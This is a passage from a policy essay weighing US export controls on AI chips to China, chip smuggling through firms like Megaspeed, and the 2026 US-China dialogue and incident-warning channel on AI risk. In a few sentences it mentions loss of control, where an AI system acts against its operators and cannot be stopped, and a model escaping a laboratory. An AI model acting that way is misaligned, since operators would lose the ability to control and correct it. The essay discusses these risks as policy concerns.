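The case for dependence requires Beijing's cooperation. Singleton doubted from the start that Beijing would cooperate, and told Nellis and colleagues in December 2025 that "paranoia and pride" drove the Chinese state's attitude to American chips. A month earlier, Chinese authorities had reportedly ordered state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, according to Castro's ITIF commentary *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026). In FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), Singleton's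 colleague Jack Burnham says he thinks Beijing lets in some H200s to relieve its AI companies while domestic chipmakers catch up, and that it can stop whenever it likes.

Beijing's reluctance weakens Huang's argument more than Singleton's. It is turning away most of the chips on offer, so it is not becoming dependent on them, and it is pursuing self-reliance even though Washington has agreed to sell. In December 2025, McGuire called China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That explanation is less convincing now that Beijing has held back the H200 for most of a year, although it may still be hoping for Blackwells.

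The refusal is awkward for Singleton too, because Beijing has recently done much of the denying itself. McGuire had calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce in a year until 2028 at the earliest. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November. An American ban would have changed little so far, but it would block imports if Beijing changed its mind. That matters because hundreds of thousands of H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

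### Whether Nvidia needs the money

Designing each new generation of chips is expensive, and ITIF argues that the American market is too small to pay for it. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the 2025 restrictions on the H20 alone. If Chinese customers spend that money with Huawei instead, it will fund Huawei's research.

Singleton and Fedasiuk disagreed, saying that buyers outside China already want more chips than the industry can make. While that lasts, Nvidia can sell elsewhere any chip it doesn't sell in China. Fedasiuk added that it was "a fool's errand" to supply Chinese laboratories whose free models compete with American ones abroad.

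Their answer is convincing as long as the shortage lasts, but it doesn't cover the cost of chips that Nvidia designed for China and can no longer sell there. It also applies much less well to toolmakers, whose machines are the target of the most important new restrictions Singleton's side wants. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, the Taiwanese report says.

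AI developers don't all share Nvidia's interest. Anthropic supports tighter controls because it thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many hawks believe the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power before that happens. Anthropic also favours limits on how fast companies develop the most powerful models, which it thinks the United States can accept only if China slows down too. It has a commercial interest as well, since it competes with Chinese laboratories and needs the same scarce chips.

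### What smuggling proves

Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. In March, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that smugglers had diverted more than $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Opponents of controls can cite such cases as proof that the policy doesn't work. Singleton and Fedasiuk concluded the opposite, because China would not need a black market if it could buy the chips openly.

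The black market in chips shows that Chinese companies want them and can't easily buy them legally, but not that denial works. A black market would exist whether smugglers brought in 10,000 chips a year at twice the normal price or a million at slightly above it, but only in the first case would the policy deny China much. To tell which case is closer to the truth, we would need to know how many chips get through, how much extra they cost and how long they take to arrive.

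Grunewald's estimate is the best evidence on quantity, and it complicates both sides' arguments. If smuggled and rented chips supply almost half of China's computing power, the controls have let a lot through. Yet Rhodium still puts the American advantage at about six or seven times in 2027 under current or looser policies, so these chips have not come close to ending China's shortage. Much of what Grunewald counts was also legal, which reflects a gap in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in another country as long as a Chinese company didn't own them.

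The Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of using both routes. Grunewald cites reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, over three times his estimate of the number of H200s that entered China under licence. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of the hardware also went to China, which Megaspeed denies. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses.

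Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. Senators pressed him on how many had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found his answers evasive. Singleton doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the case.

The Commerce Department has since tried to close both routes. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to McGuire, it also bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy. Four days later the department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can sell them without a licence. Shilov (2026) pointed out in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves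 potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that weaker chips might still get through. McGuire identified a larger gap in that suppliers can still sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. One of those firms had reportedly been a main supplier to Megaspeed.

Castro prefers targeted enforcement of this kind to the broader bills in Congress, which he fears would burden legitimate cloud services and drive customers away from American suppliers. But those who want to sell more chips to China need the leaks stopped as much as Singleton does. Rhodium considers stopping them a precondition for either of its policies, since Washington can't gain much leverage from licensed sales if Chinese companies can get the same chips without a licence.

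## Whether to bargain with Beijing over chips and AI safety

Singleton wants chip controls kept out of bargaining with Beijing, which would prevent Washington from using them as leverage. On the April 2026 briefing call, a month before Trump's visit to Beijing, he warned against making export controls "transactional", or something to trade away at a summit. In the remarks FDD Action published, he said this could turn a long-term advantage into "a short-term diplomatic giveaway" and would be "an exercise in superpower suicide".

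Singleton has a point, because some concessions last much longer than others. China can promise to buy soybeans and stop the following season, but an AI chip keeps working for years after delivery, and nobody can take back a model trained on it.

Fedasiuk made a slightly different argument on the same call, saying it helps when Congress sets "the floor of America's negotiating position". A floor stops a president from loosening the rules too far, but he can still bargain above it, for example by holding off on new restrictions. Washington had already done that when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025. The United States put a one-year pause on a planned rule that would have extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and missiles.

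### Singleton's account of the stalemate

Singleton discusses the Busan deal in FDD's *The U.S.-China Superpower Stalemate* (2026), an essay he wrote after Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May. He calls the U.S.-China relationship "mutually assured disruption", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each country can badly damage the other's economy by cutting off supplies, so neither wants a complete break.

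But economic restrictions, unlike nuclear weapons, can be used in limited ways, and both governments keep using them. The truce survived hostile moves by both sides after Busan. Washington tightened technology controls, punished Chinese companies tied to Iranian oil and approved $11 billion of arms for Taiwan. Beijing restricted more industrial supplies and ordered Chinese refiners not to comply with American sanctions.

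Singleton thinks both sides mainly want time. Xi believes American power is weakening, but China's economy is under pressure and its technology companies still depend on supplies that Washington can cut off. A calm period keeps foreign companies tied to China and gives Beijing a chance to work around the controls. The United States needs time to build factories, secure critical minerals and agree with its allies on controls that hold. Singleton concludes that the United States "has to use stability to build", while China can use it to wait. If Washington relaxes, Beijing gains from the truce without conceding anything.

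CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) describes Beijing's motives similarly, including its wish to prevent new export controls. Still, the contrast between waiting and building is too simple, because China is building too. Singleton acknowledges that it wants to "build around American technology controls".

If China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, tightening chip controls is riskier before the United States has other suppliers. Singleton wants both tight controls and less dependence on China, but he doesn't say how hard Washington should push until it has reduced that dependence. In September 2026, the White House was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

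He grants that the rivalry has become more predictable, since each government now expects the other's tariffs and controls to last. But he warns that both could "mistake repetition for control" and lose command of a cycle they think they can manage. His preferred policy carries this risk, as does Beijing's.

So far, the summits don't seem to have produced the giveaway he feared. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and after their last meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. The next tests will come soon, as the two leaders expect to meet in Miami in mid-December and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

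### What the two governments have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. According to China's official account, its delegation objected there to American restrictions on Chinese AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments held no further formal talks on AI risks before Trump's visit in May 2026, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

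During that visit the two presidents agreed to start talks again, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent described their purpose narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks within four to eight weeks.

Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during talks mostly about trade. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in one sentence, without details.

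At the Washington summit later that week, the governments turned the proposal into an agreement, announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. More importantly, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither side explained which incidents would call for a warning.

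They left that question for a second session in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the Chinese side hoped to settle. First, the two countries would define a major risk and a serious loss of control. Second, they would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Third, other countries would have a larger role.

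It is unclear whether that session took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Two weeks earlier, Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were still setting up the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen summit that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. A decision to launch a nuclear missile is a fairly definite event, whereas "major" and "involved" could mean many things in a war where software picks targets and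 an officer approves them in seconds.

Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the September summit might be remembered as "a fatal blunder". Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis channels could help keep U.S.-China relations stable for longer. Both judgements can be right, because a warning channel is worth having even if it does nothing to slow the development of dangerous systems.

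### Why supporters want a dialogue

People who favour talks usually assume that neither country can manage the worst risks of AI alone. Their main concern is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, warned in May that this could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead an international response.

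Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes a more specific danger, in which a malfunctioning AI system does damage in another country and that country's government mistakes it for a deliberate attack. Neither government can prevent that misunderstanding by itself, however careful its own companies are. A call explaining the malfunction would help if the other government believed it.

The premise is weaker for other risks. American companies build the most capable models, so Washington could reduce much of the immediate danger by requiring them to test and guard those models properly, without asking Beijing for anything. But if Chinese laboratories are about seven months behind and release their models freely, American precautions will not keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long. The case for Chinese cooperation is strongest for accidents that might be misread and for freely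 available models. Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors addresses the second of these.

Most of the Chinese experts quoted in the newsletter want fairly limited cooperation. Xiao thinks a sweeping agreement is "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a shared vocabulary. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would start from the nuclear understanding and bring in other nuclear powers. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he would work out detailed limits instead. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also expected narrow cooperation rather than a pact to slow AI down.

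### Three approaches to talks

Singleton's warning most clearly rules out a trade in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The Chinese proposals in the newsletter don't include such a trade, at least openly. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest, saying that AI security shouldn't become a justification for restricting civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange. Renting chips is a cloud service, so her condition would cover part of what Washington has been trying to stop.

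A second approach is to talk while keeping the controls, roughly as the Trump administration does now. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and in the same interview called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The most cautious approach is to talk but sign nothing. Officials could compare tests, warn each other about accidents and learn how the other side thinks, without promising to limit their own AI. This avoids the risk that the United States keeps a promise and China doesn't, but it also gives up any chance of a joint slowdown. The dialogue created in September comes close to this, since its stated purpose is to "exchange views".

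Singleton does not appear to have said publicly which of these he prefers, and his May essay doesn't mention AI. His view of bargaining suggests that he could accept a warning channel, because the United States would give up little for it, but would oppose trading chips for one. He would probably also suspect Beijing of using long negotiations to delay new controls, though none of this means he opposes safety talks as such.

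### Verification and linkage

Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected Trump and Xi to agree on little when they met in September. One reason for such pessimism is that promises about AI are hard to check. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its electricity use gives some idea of its size, but neither shows whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or running an online shop. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy to another building. Even counting chips is difficult, as Nvidia found when it inspected Megaspeed's warehouses.

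Incident reports have a different weakness, because a government that admits a model escaped from a laboratory also reveals to its rival what the model can do and how poorly the laboratory guarded it. The government may prefer to keep quiet, and the other side may never find out. Reporting is most likely when the damage has already crossed a border and silence would look like guilt. Such reports would still cover Xiao's case of a malfunction mistaken for an attack.

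The other common objection is that China will make safety talks depend on concessions elsewhere. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with AI talks whenever Washington tightened chip controls.

Events in autumn 2026 are some evidence against this. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones. Xi still met Trump three days later and, by Bessent's account, reached the agreement on military AI. Chinese commentators had been expecting tighter controls since July, according to Asia Times (2026). But this is only one meeting, and China might refuse by postponing a session rather than by announcing a refusal.

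### Whether denial and dialogue conflict

Supporters of controls can argue that a lead gives American laboratories more time for safety testing. Suppose the laboratories are seven months ahead and need three months to test a new model thoroughly. They could test it and still release it four months ahead of China. If denying China compute stretched the lead to 12 months, they could release it nine months ahead.

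The time gained through chip controls makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety work. A laboratory that waits three months may keep its lead over China and still lose customers to an American competitor, so the companies would have to slow down together. Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, saying it would help China catch up. By that reasoning, no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down for safety, and controls would give the United States more time in its competition with China without making anyone safer from AI itself.

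Denial could also change which agreements Beijing is willing to sign. China would have little reason to accept a freeze on computing power while American companies had several times as much, because the freeze would make China's disadvantage permanent. It would have more reason to accept limits on the most advanced models, which would hold back the leader first. This may help explain why Xi urged safeguards in September while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Xi may also be sincerely worried, but a country that is behind gives up little by calling for restraint. A warning channel would be the easiest agreement to combine with denial, because it favours neither side much.

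Washington could use controls as leverage for a safety agreement, but the H200 would be a weak offer because Beijing has let so few into the mainland. Washington would have to offer something Beijing wants more, probably Blackwells, chipmaking machines or more access to rented chips. Selling Blackwells or chipmaking machines would be the sort of irreversible concession Singleton warns about, and Washington might be unable to check the promises it received in return.

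Rented chips would suit a bargain better than exported ones. An American cloud company keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer that breaks the terms. China would still keep any model it had trained by then, so the arrangement would carry some of the same risk. But the United States could stop the supply of computing power within hours, rather than waiting years for exported chips to wear out. The United States could also threaten tighter rules, which fits Singleton's position more easily because it doesn't require loosening existing controls. However, Beijing can respond with restrictions of its own, as Singleton notes in his essay.
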